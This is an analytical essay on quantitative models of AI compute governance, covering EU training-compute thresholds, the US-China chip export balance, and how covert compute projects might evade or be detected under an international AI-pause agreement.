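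The EU hasn't decided whether to update the threshold. A review was among the Commission's priorities for 2026, according to an internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April, experts and EU governments had urged an update but the Commission had not committed to one. The choice matters more now that the Commission can enforce the rules. It can impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, evaluate AI models, and restrict their access to the market, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

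### Choosing a threshold to meet a target

Suppose a regulator can handle at most 100 AI models by the end of 2028. In Kumar and Manning's projection, a threshold of 10²⁵ covers too many models in more than 95% of runs, since even the low end of its range is 103. A threshold of 10²⁶ meets the target in more than half of runs, with a median of 81 models, but the high end is 148. At 10²⁷ the high end is 56. The regulator could pick 10²⁶ if better-than-even odds were enough, but would need 10²⁷ for 95% confidence.

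A second target could require the rule to cover at least 10 AI models by the end of 2026. A threshold of 10²⁷ would almost certainly miss this target, because its range for that date is 0 to 5 models. No fixed threshold in the table meets both targets with 95% confidence. A threshold that started at 10²⁶ and later moved to 10²⁷ could meet both if AI models below the new threshold were no longer counted.

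Neither target measures risk. A threshold of 10³⁰ FLOP would meet any ceiling on the count because it would cover no models. A relative threshold can hold the count near 15 a year while the AI models just below it become far more capable. In the example above, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in two years would be exempt, although it would be twice the size of the largest run known today and would use better algorithms. Epoch AI cites estimates that algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 each year. Kumar and Manning point out that the choice between fixed and relative thresholds depends partly on whether the danger comes from the absolute amount of compute or from being near the frontier.

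The two projections' counts don't translate directly into legal workload either, because some AI models above 10²⁵ FLOP will never go on sale in Europe, and companies that modify someone else's AI model may acquire duties of their own. Neither projection accounts for developers who keep their training runs just below a threshold.

### Measurement error

An AI model near a threshold can land on either side of it depending on how its training compute is estimated. *Training Compute Thresholds* compares the hardware and formula methods described earlier. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the simple formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and one that accounts for the length of the training texts gives 4.06 × 10²⁵. Both are well above the EU threshold. But the two methods can differ by up to a factor of two, and across 23 AI models they differed by a factor of about 1.4.

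The study recommends that developers calculate both figures and report their harmonic mean, which is closer to the lower one than the ordinary average is. If a hypothetical AI model came to 8 × 10²⁴ by the formula and 1.3 × 10²⁵ by the hardware method, the harmonic mean would be 9.9 × 10²⁴, just under the threshold. The ordinary average would be 1.05 × 10²⁵, just over it, and the heavier duties would apply. The 30% error that the European Commission allows is wide enough to cover both results.

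Outsiders have more difficulty, because they often have to estimate a model's compute from its test scores. When Epoch AI tried this on AI models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but the estimate from its scores was 1.5 × 10²⁵, which would have put it over the threshold. Compiling a list of models over the threshold also takes considerable judgement. Inflection-2.5's developer reported using 40% of GPT-4's compute, which works out at 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but Epoch AI lists the model at 10²⁵ because it outperforms an earlier model from the same company that used that much.

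In Kumar and Manning's table, the median number of AI models covered at the end of 2028 is 84 lower with a threshold of 10²⁶ than with one of 10²⁵. A factor of two is about three-tenths of the distance between those thresholds on a logarithmic scale, so if everyone overestimated compute by a factor of two, the count above 10²⁵ would rise by about 25. Errors in both directions would partly cancel in the total but would still put the wrong AI models on the list. Under a reporting rule, such errors would mostly lead to unnecessary or missing reports, but under a treaty that banned training runs above a threshold, they could look like cheating.

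### Does training compute still track capability?

Even a perfect count of the models above a compute threshold is useful only if training compute is a reasonable guide to what a model can do, and several developments have made it a less reliable guide.

Reasoning models do much of their computation at run time, before they answer, and this doesn't count as training compute. The compute used for a distilled model's teacher doesn't count either. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini are probably all below 10²⁵ FLOP because they are small.

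Post-training, the tuning that follows the main training run, can take very little compute. *Training Compute Thresholds* examines a version of Llama 3.1 405B that developers tuned to produce answers people prefer. The tuning took about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or roughly 1/80,000 of the original training compute, and raised the model's average test score from 58.2 to 61.2. The gain is modest, but the experts note that such methods can improve particular skills much more, perhaps including dangerous ones. Post-training for reasoning took a larger share of DeepSeek-R1's compute, about 20%.

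The EU's rule on modified AI models would cover neither. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the EU guidelines' rule of thumb is that a company that modifies a model becomes a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. If another company had done R1's post-training, it would have used about a quarter of the base model's training compute.

Size is also a poor way to rank the leading models by capability. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Grok 4 was pre-trained on more data than any other AI model at the time but wasn't judged markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. One suspected reason is that its developer lacked other companies' algorithmic improvements.

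The usual reply is that a threshold is only a first filter, which can be applied before training starts, when there is no model to test. That seems a good answer to the Grok 4 comparison, at least for a fixed threshold low enough to catch all the leading AI models. It's less convincing for a relative threshold, because one very large, inefficient training run would raise the threshold and could exempt smaller AI models that are just as capable.

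The reply also fails if developers stop training larger base models and get most of their gains from post-training that uses little compute. *Training Compute Thresholds* concedes that this would make compute thresholds useless for prevention, though in 2025 its experts saw no sign of it happening. Under the AI Act, the Commission can still classify a model below 10²⁵ FLOP as a systemic risk. The projected counts include only models above the threshold, so the more the Commission uses this power, the further its workload will exceed those counts.

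## How do models compare rules on chip exports?

A reporting threshold leaves every chip where it is. An export rule changes who gets the chips, so models of export rules are mostly bookkeeping. They add up the compute that each country acquires in a year under each rule, then divide one total by the other:

R = U / (D + L + S)

U is the compute that American users acquire, D is what Chinese factories make, L is what Chinese companies import legally, and S is what smugglers bring in. R is then the American advantage. Some analysts also count chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

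In an invented case, the leader acquires 100 units a year and the rival makes 4, so R is 25. The leader then lets its chip companies sell the rival 10 units. If factories can make 10 extra units (elastic supply), R falls to 100/14, or 7.1. If the factories are already full and the 10 units come out of the leader's supply, R falls to 90/14, or 6.4. The two results are close because most of the drop comes from the rival's total growing from 4 to 14.

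The starting point matters more. If smugglers were already bringing the rival 5 units and would stop once it could buy legally, R would be 11.1 before the sales and, with elastic supply, 7.1 afterwards. The same 10 units therefore reduce the leader's advantage by 18 points compared with a ban that stops all smuggling, but by only 4 compared with a ban that lets those 5 units through.

### Filling in the terms

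Legal imports are the easiest term to estimate because they appear in company accounts. Epoch AI estimates them from China's share of Nvidia's revenue, which was about 13% in 2024. The estimates are less precise for chips that Nvidia sold worldwide. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts Chinese purchases of the A100, an older Nvidia chip, at about 198,000 (62,000 H100-equivalents) before the US restricted it in October 2022.

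China's domestic production of AI chips depends on whichever part is scarcest. Each chip needs a processor and several stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which feed it data. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, would soon stop being the bottleneck for Huawei's Ascend chips, which would leave memory as the limit. *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), from the American think tank Institute for Progress, cites a forecast of 2.2 million Chinese-made stacks in 2026. At eight stacks per chip, that would be enough for 275,000 of Huawei's best chips, however many processors SMIC made. Even counting stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory, Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026.

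Smuggling is much harder to measure. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents through 2025, roughly a third of China's total compute, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and the rest of the estimate is inferred undetected smuggling.

ChinaTalk's tally, which includes estimated access to Western cloud services, comes to about 2.7 million H100-equivalents. A companion piece estimates 2.8 million, based on the work that Chinese AI companies need to do. The second estimate only weakly supports the first, because its author had already seen the first figure and admits to a lot of guesswork.

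Analysts then have to convert all these chips to one unit, and the exchange rate depends on what the chips are for. Specifications in the Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) allow at least four rates between the H200, an H100 with more and faster memory, and the B300, Nvidia's flagship in late 2025. One B300 is worth:

- 1.7 H200s in memory bandwidth, which usually limits how fast a finished AI model runs
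- 2.5 in calculations with 8-bit numbers, the leading format for training
- 3.8 in total processing performance, the measure in US export rules, which multiplies speed by the number of bits
- 7.6 if the B300 can do the same work with 4-bit numbers, which the H200 doesn't support

A single total also assumes that enough weak chips can replace a strong one. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said roughly that when he argued that China already has enough compute, but ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* disputes his claim. In practice, weak chips perform worse than their specifications suggest. Huawei's Ascend 910C has about three-quarters of the H200's processing power on paper, but DeepSeek's researchers found that it performs only 60% as well as an H100.

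### From a ban to unrestricted sales

The Institute for Progress wrote its Blackwell report when the US government was considering sales of the B30A, a half-size version of the B300. The institute expects US companies to produce 26.1 million H100-equivalents in 2026, with 75% (19.6 million) going to American users and 25% to partner countries. It estimates China's production at about 0.63 million by averaging two estimates of Huawei's output and adding 50% for other companies. American users would therefore get about 31 times as much computing power as China produces.

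The report then varies how many chips reach China and whether supply can expand. These are its results, with the volumes converted to H100-equivalents:

| Chips reaching China in 2026 | Millions of H100-equivalents | US advantage, elastic supply | US advantage, inelastic supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 31 | 31 |
| Smuggled chips, 4% of US output | 1.0 | 11.7 | 11.2 |
| 26% of Nvidia's planned output | 4.3 | 4.0 | 3.3 |
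| 45% of Nvidia's planned output | 7.4 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| 45% of all US companies' planned output | 11.7 | 1.6 | 0.9 |

(The text describes the last elastic case as 31% of planned output, but that would give an advantage of 2.2. The published 1.6 follows from 45%.)

The top row is the least reliable. The two estimates of Huawei's output differ by a factor of 2.6, and replacing their average with one or the other makes the advantage 56 or 22. In the third row, the same swap only changes the result from 4.2 to 3.8, because imports are much larger than Huawei's output. The model is therefore much better at showing that large sales would shrink the advantage than at showing how large the advantage is without them.

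The second row depends on the assumption that smugglers take 4% of American output, the share the report calculates for 2024. Because output grows, 4% comes to about a million H100-equivalents in one year, more than Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling through 2025. Halving the smuggled share raises the advantage to 17, and doubling the share lowers the advantage to 7. The report attributes smuggling to poor enforcement, but the model has no variable for enforcement, so it can't show the effect of adding inspectors.

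If the target is at least a tenfold advantage, a ban meets it even with smuggling included, though only barely if Huawei's output is at the higher estimate. None of the scenarios in the table that allow legal sales meet it.

Whether supply can expand depends on the batch of chips. In *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), the Institute for Progress found weak public evidence that selling H200s already in Nvidia's warehouses would leave American customers with fewer chips, and strong evidence that making new ones would. An H200 uses six stacks of memory, and a B200 uses eight of the same kind. If memory is the limit, making 100,000 H200s for China delays about 75,000 B200s. Each B200 is more than twice as fast as an H200, so the US loses 1.7 units of compute for every unit China gains. In the invented case above, the leader would lose 17 units instead of 10, and R would be 5.9.

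### Where 21 to 49 and 1.2 come from

The most widely quoted figures come from the Institute for Progress's Hopper report, named after the generation of chips that includes the H200. It estimates that, without exports or smuggling, the US would have an advantage of 21 to 49 times in compute produced in 2026. The range reflects the choice of number format, not uncertainty about how many chips each country will make. The advantage is 21 times if everyone calculates with 8-bit numbers, and 49 times if American companies use 4-bit numbers wherever their chips allow it, which makes a B300 count three times as much.

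With unrestricted H200 sales, the advantage falls to between 1.3 and 4.0 in the 8-bit case and between 2.1 and 6.7 in the 4-bit case. (The report's summary gives the lowest figure as 1.2.) The scenarios assume that Chinese buyers would spend as much as they would have on Blackwell chips and get 70% of the compute, with up to $15 billion in government subsidies.

Quoting "49 times without exports, 1.2 times with them" exaggerates the effect of the export decision. The first figure assumes 4-bit calculation and no smuggling, while the second assumes 8-bit calculation and some smuggled Blackwells. A fairer comparison would use the same number format throughout and start from a ban with some smuggling, which gives an advantage of 11 or 12 times in the earlier report. Large export sales would still greatly reduce that advantage.

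Neither report counts chips that are already installed. The Blackwell report puts the existing American lead in AI supercomputers at about fivefold, far less than the American lead in new chips. If the leader starts with 50 units and the rival with 10, and they add 31 and 1 in a year, the ratio of their totals rises from 5 to 7.4, well below the 31-to-1 ratio of new chips.

### The same chips, three different increases

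In January 2026 the US Commerce Department allowed exports of chips up to the level of the H200, with sales to China capped at half of the volume sold to American customers. *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, estimates the cap at about 890,000 chips and concludes that they would raise China's processing power by over 250% relative to its projected 2026 baseline.

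Adding the same 890,000 chips to the Institute for Progress's 0.63 million gives an increase of about 140%. Adding them to ChinaTalk's count of all the compute China already has gives 33%. The 250% figure implies a baseline of roughly 350,000 H100-equivalents, which is too small to be China's whole stock but close to what the Institute for Progress's method gives with the lower estimate of Huawei's output. The percentage therefore depends heavily on whether the baseline is a year's supply or the whole stock, and on the guess about Huawei's output.

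The Institute for Progress estimates that sales at the cap would cut the American advantage from 31-fold to about 13-fold, or to 7.6-fold if smuggling continued at the assumed rate. The January rule therefore meets the tenfold target only if smuggling mostly stops.

*China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's paper for the Council on Foreign Relations, compares Nvidia and Huawei instead of two countries. He estimates each company's total compute by multiplying the number of chips it might make by the chip performance in its published plans. Huawei makes one million chips in 2026 in his median case and two million in his aggressive case. Even in the aggressive case, Huawei produces about 5% as much compute as Nvidia in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

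A Huawei share of 4% implies a 25-fold advantage before adjustment. Comparing it with the 31 above requires adding the other companies on both sides and removing the partner countries' quarter, which lowers it to about 20. McGuire also expects Nvidia to produce about twice as much compute in 2026 as the Institute for Progress's figures imply. He treats three million H200s as about 9% of Nvidia's compute that year, while on the Institute's figures they would be 18%.

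In McGuire's export scenario, China buys those three million H200s in 2026, which would give it more compute than it could make itself in any year before 2028 or 2029. He was writing before the January rule, whose cap is less than a third of that number. The volume matters more than most of the other assumptions. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) likewise argued that the significance of the decision depends on whether the US sells a few hundred thousand of these chips or several million. The Institute for Progress estimates that, without smuggling, selling 300,000 would leave the US with an advantage of 21, and selling three million would leave it with an advantage of 5.4.

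A national ratio also doesn't show how much compute a single developer could have. IAPS calculates that 280,000 H200s would give DeepSeek as much compute as xAI's Colossus 2, one of the largest American data centres, had in March 2026. That is less than a third of the cap, so Beijing could bring one company level with a leading American site while China as a whole stayed far behind. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that compute should be the main measure of the competition, but warns analysts against measuring whatever is easiest to quantify. An analyst worried about one very capable Chinese model should probably track the largest cluster as well as the national total.

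### What happened to the H200

Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s by January 2026. Nvidia had about 700,000 in stock and made another 250,000 before pausing production in early March to wait for Beijing's approval. In mid-March Huang said the approvals had come through and production would restart.

Hardly any of this turned into sales. According to the newsletter AI Central, Chinese customs agents were instructed to block the chips, and Beijing told companies to use Nvidia hardware only in their overseas operations. US rules required the exported chips to stay inside China, so a company could not obey both governments. In April the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, confirmed that Nvidia had earned nothing from H200 sales to China.

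The export scenarios were conditional, so the missing sales don't refute them. But the Institute for Progress also expected Chinese restrictions on Nvidia's weaker chips to be short-lived or to shrink, and expected Chinese companies to buy H200s in large volumes. McGuire called the earlier refusal of the H20, a weakened chip that Nvidia designed for China, "almost certainly a negotiating tactic". Beijing has since received a much better offer, yet so far it has still kept the chips out.

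The accounts treat legal imports as something that Washington decides and Chinese demand then fills. A better version would be

L = min(what Washington licenses, what Beijing admits, what companies want to buy, what factories can supply)

By April the second term was zero or close to it, so the size of the American cap had no effect. Beijing's choice wasn't obvious in advance. ETO's *Acceleration or Autonomy?* describes a Chinese "buy" camp that wanted the best available chips, for fear of falling further behind the US. A modeller could have run the scenarios with and without Beijing's consent, but an abrupt reversal by either government is harder to include.

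### Do export controls speed up Chinese chipmaking?

The main objection to these accounts is that they hold Chinese production fixed. The Institute for Progress uses the same 0.63 million in every row of its table, whether China can import no chips or ten million. If a ban pushes Chinese customers towards domestic chips, it should eventually raise production there. ITIF's *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025) argues that the American ban "had been achieving exactly what China wanted", because Beijing would rather its companies buy domestic chips, even if they are worse.

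Testing this takes a model that runs over several years. A simple version is

D(t+1) = (1 + g + b) · D(t)

where D is the rival's own output, g is its normal growth and b is the extra growth caused by a ban. Suppose the rival makes 4 units in the first year and g is 40%. With exports allowed, it also buys 10 units a year. If the ban adds another 40 points of growth, the rival acquires more compute under the ban from the fourth year onwards, and its running total overtakes in the sixth. If the ban adds only 10 points, those dates move to the seventh and ninth years.

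The answer depends almost entirely on b, and it's hard to see how anyone could estimate it, because China is a single case in which the controls, the subsidies and the growth of AI all arrived together. Oxford Economics' *US chip exports unlikely to derail China’s local production push* (2026) says that China accelerated its efforts after American restrictions began in 2019, but that those efforts were longstanding. A modeller would therefore have to choose b. A system of equations in which American controls and Chinese investment respond to each other would need several more coefficients of the same kind. It would look more scientific than the bookkeeping, but its results would still reflect the modeller's beliefs about substitution.

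The Institute for Progress replies that b is close to zero for now. Chinese factories lack the equipment and memory to meet even existing demand, so extra demand wouldn't increase production. Beijing will also guarantee Huawei a market even if imports are allowed, for example by keeping foreign chips out of critical infrastructure. On this view, imports add to China's compute while displacing almost no domestic production.

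For 2026 alone, the reply is convincing. A ban that kept out 4.3 million H100-equivalents, as in the third row of the table, would backfire that year only if it made Chinese production almost eight times larger. Domestic chips' share of the Chinese market, which is sometimes used to suggest that China is catching up, can be high simply because imports are scarce. TrendForce's *China’s CSPs and OEMs likely to Actively Procure H200* (2025) projected that domestic chips would take half of China's AI chip market in 2026, but that could still be a very small number of chips.

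The reply gets weaker with time. Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to ease as Chinese production grows through 2030, leaving the weaker processors as the bottleneck. AI Central reports that SMIC plans to double its capacity for 7-nanometre chips, the most advanced it makes in volume, during 2026. The Institute for Progress's forecast assumes that the US and its allies maintain and tighten their controls on chipmaking equipment. If those controls hold, b stays small and a chip ban has little downside, but if they fail, the ban could create the competitor it was meant to hold back.

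Another version of the objection concerns software. With no Nvidia chips to buy, China's best programmers would have to work on Huawei's unreliable software and might fix it. The Institute for Progress accepts that this is plausible but thinks it's too late to prevent it. Beijing had already made DeepSeek use Huawei chips, and DeepSeek failed to complete a training run as a result.

Beijing's refusal of the H200 weakens arguments both for and against exporting it. Relaxing the rule didn't win back the market because China kept promoting its own chips. The Institute for Progress and Oxford Economics had both expected that relaxing the rule would fail to do so. But the Institute for Progress also expected the chips to enter China and erode the American lead, which hadn't happened by April. As long as Beijing keeps the H200 out, permitting its export and banning it lead to nearly the same ratio,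 which still varies with smuggling, rented chips and the output of China's own factories.

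## Could a simulated agreement to limit compute be evaded?

A single covert project could defeat an agreement in which rivals restrain their own AI development, whereas a few smuggled chips barely change the ratio between two countries' total compute. Models of such agreements therefore estimate how much compute a country could hide, how soon the others would find it, and how far the hidden project could get in the meantime. These estimates have to be considered together, because ten thousand hidden chips that are never found may do more harm than a million that inspectors find within a month.

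### How many chips could stay hidden?

*AI 2040*, a written scenario from July 2026, describes an agreement between the US and China to audit nearly all of the world's AI chips. The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit that also wrote *AI 2027*, calls the scenario a recommendation, not a prediction. In one estimate from the covert-project model behind it, China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (an 80% interval) without giving the US unambiguous evidence. The estimate assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the agreement begins and does it competently, and that the US carries out its side of the plan competently too.

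The scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents in the world at the start of 2029, which allows the various published figures to be put on one scale:

| Figure | Share of world stock | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Low end of the interval | 0.1% | 200,000 |
| The covert project in the story | 0.25% | 500,000 |
| The modellers' median | 0.75% | 1.5 million |
| High end of the interval | 1.4% | 2.8 million |
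| *Introducing Plan A* | 1.5% | 3 million |

The last row comes from *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by a contributor to the scenario. In it, investigators trace 98.5% of existing chips, leaving 1.5% untraced. That 1.5% is easy to confuse with the median of 1.5 million, but on this stock the two differ by a factor of two. The essay assumes that China cheats as much as it can, so the 1.5% is probably a rounded worst case.

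The 500,000 in the story is inside the interval but only a third of the median, so it is one possible outcome, and a fairly favourable one for the agreement. The median of 1.5 million is itself a little high. When a range runs from 200,000 to 2.8 million, a factor of 14, the middle estimate is usually closer to 750,000. The AI Futures Project says its median doesn't yet allow for detection, so the median and the interval may not describe quite the same quantity.

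The agreement meets a target of at most a 2% hidden share across the whole interval. It meets a 1% target at the median but not at the high end.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) gives a rougher figure based on today's public records. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips made so far to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They treat that million, about 5% of the total, as an approximate upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. This share is more than three times the high end of the AI Futures Project's interval.

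The low figures in the table assume that governments do better than a research institute. They presumably could, since they can demand sales records and send inspectors, but they'd have to find the chips as well as their owners. Epoch AI has located the buildings that house only 15% of the 20.2 million, although it was looking only for large sites. Hiding chips on this scale is plausible, since Epoch AI's median estimate of past smuggling into China falls inside the AI Futures Project's interval.

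### Which clusters does the agreement cover?

The lower an agreement sets its compute limit, the harder it is to police. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, four of which cap training compute, at levels from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. On the assumptions used earlier, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would keep about 260,000 H100s busy for 90 days, while a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would need only about 260. Inspectors can look for a building that holds 260,000 chips, but they have little hope of spotting 260 from outside.

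MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), sets the strictest of the four ceilings, so it relies on tracking chips as well as buildings. A coalition led by the US and China would monitor every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. A cluster of 16 H100s running at half its peak speed would take about four years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so a single cluster just under the monitoring threshold isn't much of a threat.

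Many clusters working together could evade the agreement. The draft already banned this, but the ban is only useful if someone can enforce it. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes a simulator that a researcher built to study this problem. It extrapolates to larger scales from published experiments with training spread across many sites.

MIRI changed its definition as a result. Previously, a cluster counted if its processing power exceeded that of 16 H100s. Now it also counts if its chips have more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory in total, which is how much 16 H100s have. MIRI says this change nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and forces an evader to use five times as many sites.

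The increase in sites seems more important than the increase in cost. A government willing to break a treaty over superintelligence would probably pay double. But if each site has the same independent chance of exposure, a network that had a 60% chance of staying secret would have only an 8% chance with five times as many sites (0.6⁵). The 8% is too low if the same security service protects every site, because the risks are then no longer independent. MIRI's figures also depend on extrapolating to scales that nobody has tried.

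This is still one of the more useful contributions a simulation has made to compute policy, because it exposed a loophole in a specific legal definition and MIRI rewrote the definition.

### How small a site can inspectors find?

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three jobs: stopping monitored sites from breaking the rules, keeping new chips from leaving the system, and finding chips that were hidden from the start. They expect finding hidden chips to fail first as AI needs less compute. Inspectors can keep watching the chips they know about however low the limit gets, and only a few companies can make new ones. But a hidden site that needs fewer chips can be smaller, which makes it look more like an ordinary building and leaves inspectors with more buildings to check.

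Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could find most sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents or more if nobody was actively concealing them. A site with 10,000 draws about 10 megawatts, and detection gets much harder below that size. They can't rule out that an owner could hide a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think hiding 100,000 would be difficult.

The 10,000 figure comes from a single open-source project, which trained a classifier to recognise data centres in satellite images. The classifier recognised every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all the smaller ones. However, there were only four smaller sites, and the largest drew 3.2 megawatts, so the results don't show whether the classifier can recognise sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten admit that the true detection limit might be lower, and that intelligence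 agencies may have abilities that don't appear in public research.

A project with 500,000 H100-equivalents would be far above any of these sizes if it were all in one place. The AI Futures Project thinks the others would very likely detect a project that large, and it expects verification technology to be good enough by 2040 to establish whether one exists.

### How do weak signals add up?

Inspectors may never see the site itself, and have to work from indirect evidence. Say an intelligence agency thinks there's a 10% chance that a rival has a covert project, which is odds of 1 to 9. It then gets three signals: unusual electricity use, a gap in a chip seller's records, and a report from an informant. Each is three times as likely if there is a project as if there isn't. If the signals are independent, the agency can multiply them:

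1/9 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 3

The odds are now 3 to 1, or a 75% chance that the project exists.

Signals often aren't independent, though. The informant may only have heard about the gap in the records, and the analyst may have looked at the electricity data only because of the informant. In the extreme case, all three signals amount to one, so the agency should multiply by 3 only once, which gives odds of 1 to 3, or a 25% chance. In a milder case, the second signal might be worth a factor of 1.5 once the agency knows about the first, and the third a factor of 1.2, which gives a chance of about 38%.

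Correlation also makes the absence of signals less reassuring. If each signal has a 60% chance of appearing when there is a project and a 20% chance when there isn't, its absence halves the odds of a project. Three independent absences reduce the original 10% chance to 1.4%. But if one secrecy effort could suppress all three signals, their absence may halve the odds only once, which leaves the chance at about 5%. A model that wrongly assumes independence will overestimate the chance of a project when several signals appear together and underestimate it when none appear.

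Evidence that casts suspicion on a country may also be too weak to identify a particular data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide. If one in a thousand were covert, the odds that any particular site was covert would start at 1 to 999. Three independent signals about that site would raise the odds to 1 to 37, a chance of less than 3%.

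The AI Futures Project's interval depends on a similar judgement, because it estimates how much China could divert without leaving "unambiguous" evidence. Few people would call a 75% chance unambiguous. If the US were willing to act on that much suspicion, China could safely hide less, but the US would also make more false accusations.

### Does a discovery leave enough time to respond?

Finding a project is only useful if the other side can still do something about it. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models how long that takes to stop being true. Two countries pause their AI development, with the follower six months behind the leader. The follower then secretly restarts. Its monthly progress is

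own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

The second term represents knowledge that spreads from the leader. With δ at about 0.106, it closes about 10.6% of the remaining gap each month. It supplies 81% of the follower's progress at the start but shrinks as the gap closes, so the follower takes 12 months to make up a six-month lag.

During the pause, compute keeps doubling every six months, so a follower that restarts later has more chips and catches up faster. It would need 8.61 months to catch up if it cheated after one year of compliance, and 5.74 months after two. Inspectors who take ten months to notice cheating would detect it before the follower caught up if it began at the start of the pause, but not if it began a year later.

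Gan then works out when cheating pays. He gives each country a value of 2.5 for cooperating, 3.2 for cheating successfully and 1.0 for an open race, which is what a cheater gets if the other side finds out in time. If the chance of discovery is p, cheating isn't worth it when

3.2 × (1 − p) + 1.0 × p ≤ 2.5

so p has to be at least 32%. With 12 months to find the project, that takes monitoring good enough to discover a cheater after 31 months on average. As the available time shrinks, the monitoring has to improve, and its cost rises in proportion.

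Each country gains 1.5 from cooperating instead of racing, so neither will spend more than that on monitoring. At the cost Gan assumes, enough monitoring stays within that limit only while the follower needs at least 6.89 months to catch up, which stops being true 18.9 months into the pause. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last 31.8 months, and if it cost twice as much, the agreement would never be worth signing. Requiring both countries to do the same verified safety research would extend the agreement from 18.9 to 25.5 months.

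The exact dates mean very little. Gan calls his numbers illustrative and says the values he puts on survival and strategic control are not based on evidence. The finding that growing compute makes a pause harder to enforce should hold under many other numbers, as long as the countries keep adding chips.

The standard for the agreement's success is also low. At 32%, about two-thirds of attempts to cheat would still succeed. Even with the most monitoring the countries would pay for, just over half would succeed at the start of the pause. This deters a government that shares Gan's payoffs and calculates as he does, but it wouldn't reassure anyone who thinks a single successful covert project could be catastrophic. To keep cheating's success rate below 10%, the countries would need about 3.5 times as much monitoring as they could afford.

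It's also unclear whether the follower would gain anything by catching up. In Gan's own simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the paused leader, but the leader restarts on schedule after 36 months and still reaches the final milestone first. The game still assumes that a temporary lead is decisive, for instance because the follower could use it before the leader reaches that milestone.

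The pause in *AI 2040* is supposed to last five years. Gan's equations, carried forward, imply that after four years the follower would need only about two months to catch up, and that monitoring would have to cost less than a third of what he assumes. But his follower restarts its whole national programme, which would be hard to do secretly with auditors in every large data centre. His results apply better to a country that suddenly turns its declared chips to forbidden work than to one with 1% of the world's chips in hidden sites.

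### Can leaked algorithms replace missing chips?

*Introducing Plan A* reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that a covert project would need more than ten years to reach an intelligence explosion and gain a decisive advantage, mainly because it would lack compute. About half of the scenario's 200 million H100-equivalents go to AI research and development, so a covert project with 500,000 has 1/200 as much compute as the open projects.

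One objection to such an agreement is that a hidden project can copy algorithms even if it can't get chips. RAND ranks algorithmic insights among the most strategically valuable assets in AI, and reports that the compute needed for a language model to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that continued and every improvement leaked, the hidden project would make up a 200-fold shortage of compute in about five years, and could then do what the open projects could do when the agreement began.

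The AI Futures Project accepts that algorithms leak, so its plan lets the world's compute grow while restricting algorithmic research. Most progress would then come from compute, which a hidden project can't copy. If the restrictions slowed algorithmic progress to a quarter of its past rate, making up the same shortage would take about 20 years.

It may be hard to restrict compute and algorithmic progress separately. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses a model in which spending on compute also produces better algorithms. If this is right, a hidden project with few chips would discover little by itself, which supports the AI Futures Project's case. But the open projects, with more chips every year, would keep discovering things that could leak, unless the restrictions were strict enough to prevent it.

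Gan's equation can show how much this matters. The table gives the approximate time for a cheater to catch up with the paused leader. It uses Gan's starting values but holds the cheater's compute constant, since a hidden project couldn't double its chips every six months. In his model, research speed rises with the square root of compute, so a project with 1% of the compute does its own research a tenth as fast.

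| Cheater's compute | Knowledge spreads as Gan assumes | No knowledge spreads |
|---|---|---|
| Whole national programme | 16 months | 41 months |
| 1% of that | 36 months | 35 years |

With leaks, a cheater that loses 99% of its compute needs only slightly more than twice as long. Without leaks, the same loss increases the time from a few years to a few decades. The left-hand column probably exaggerates how much leaks help a small project. In Gan's model, the spread of knowledge doesn't depend on the follower's compute, so a team with almost no chips absorbs the leader's methods as quickly as a whole country does. In practice, a team has to run experiments and train models to use what it copies.

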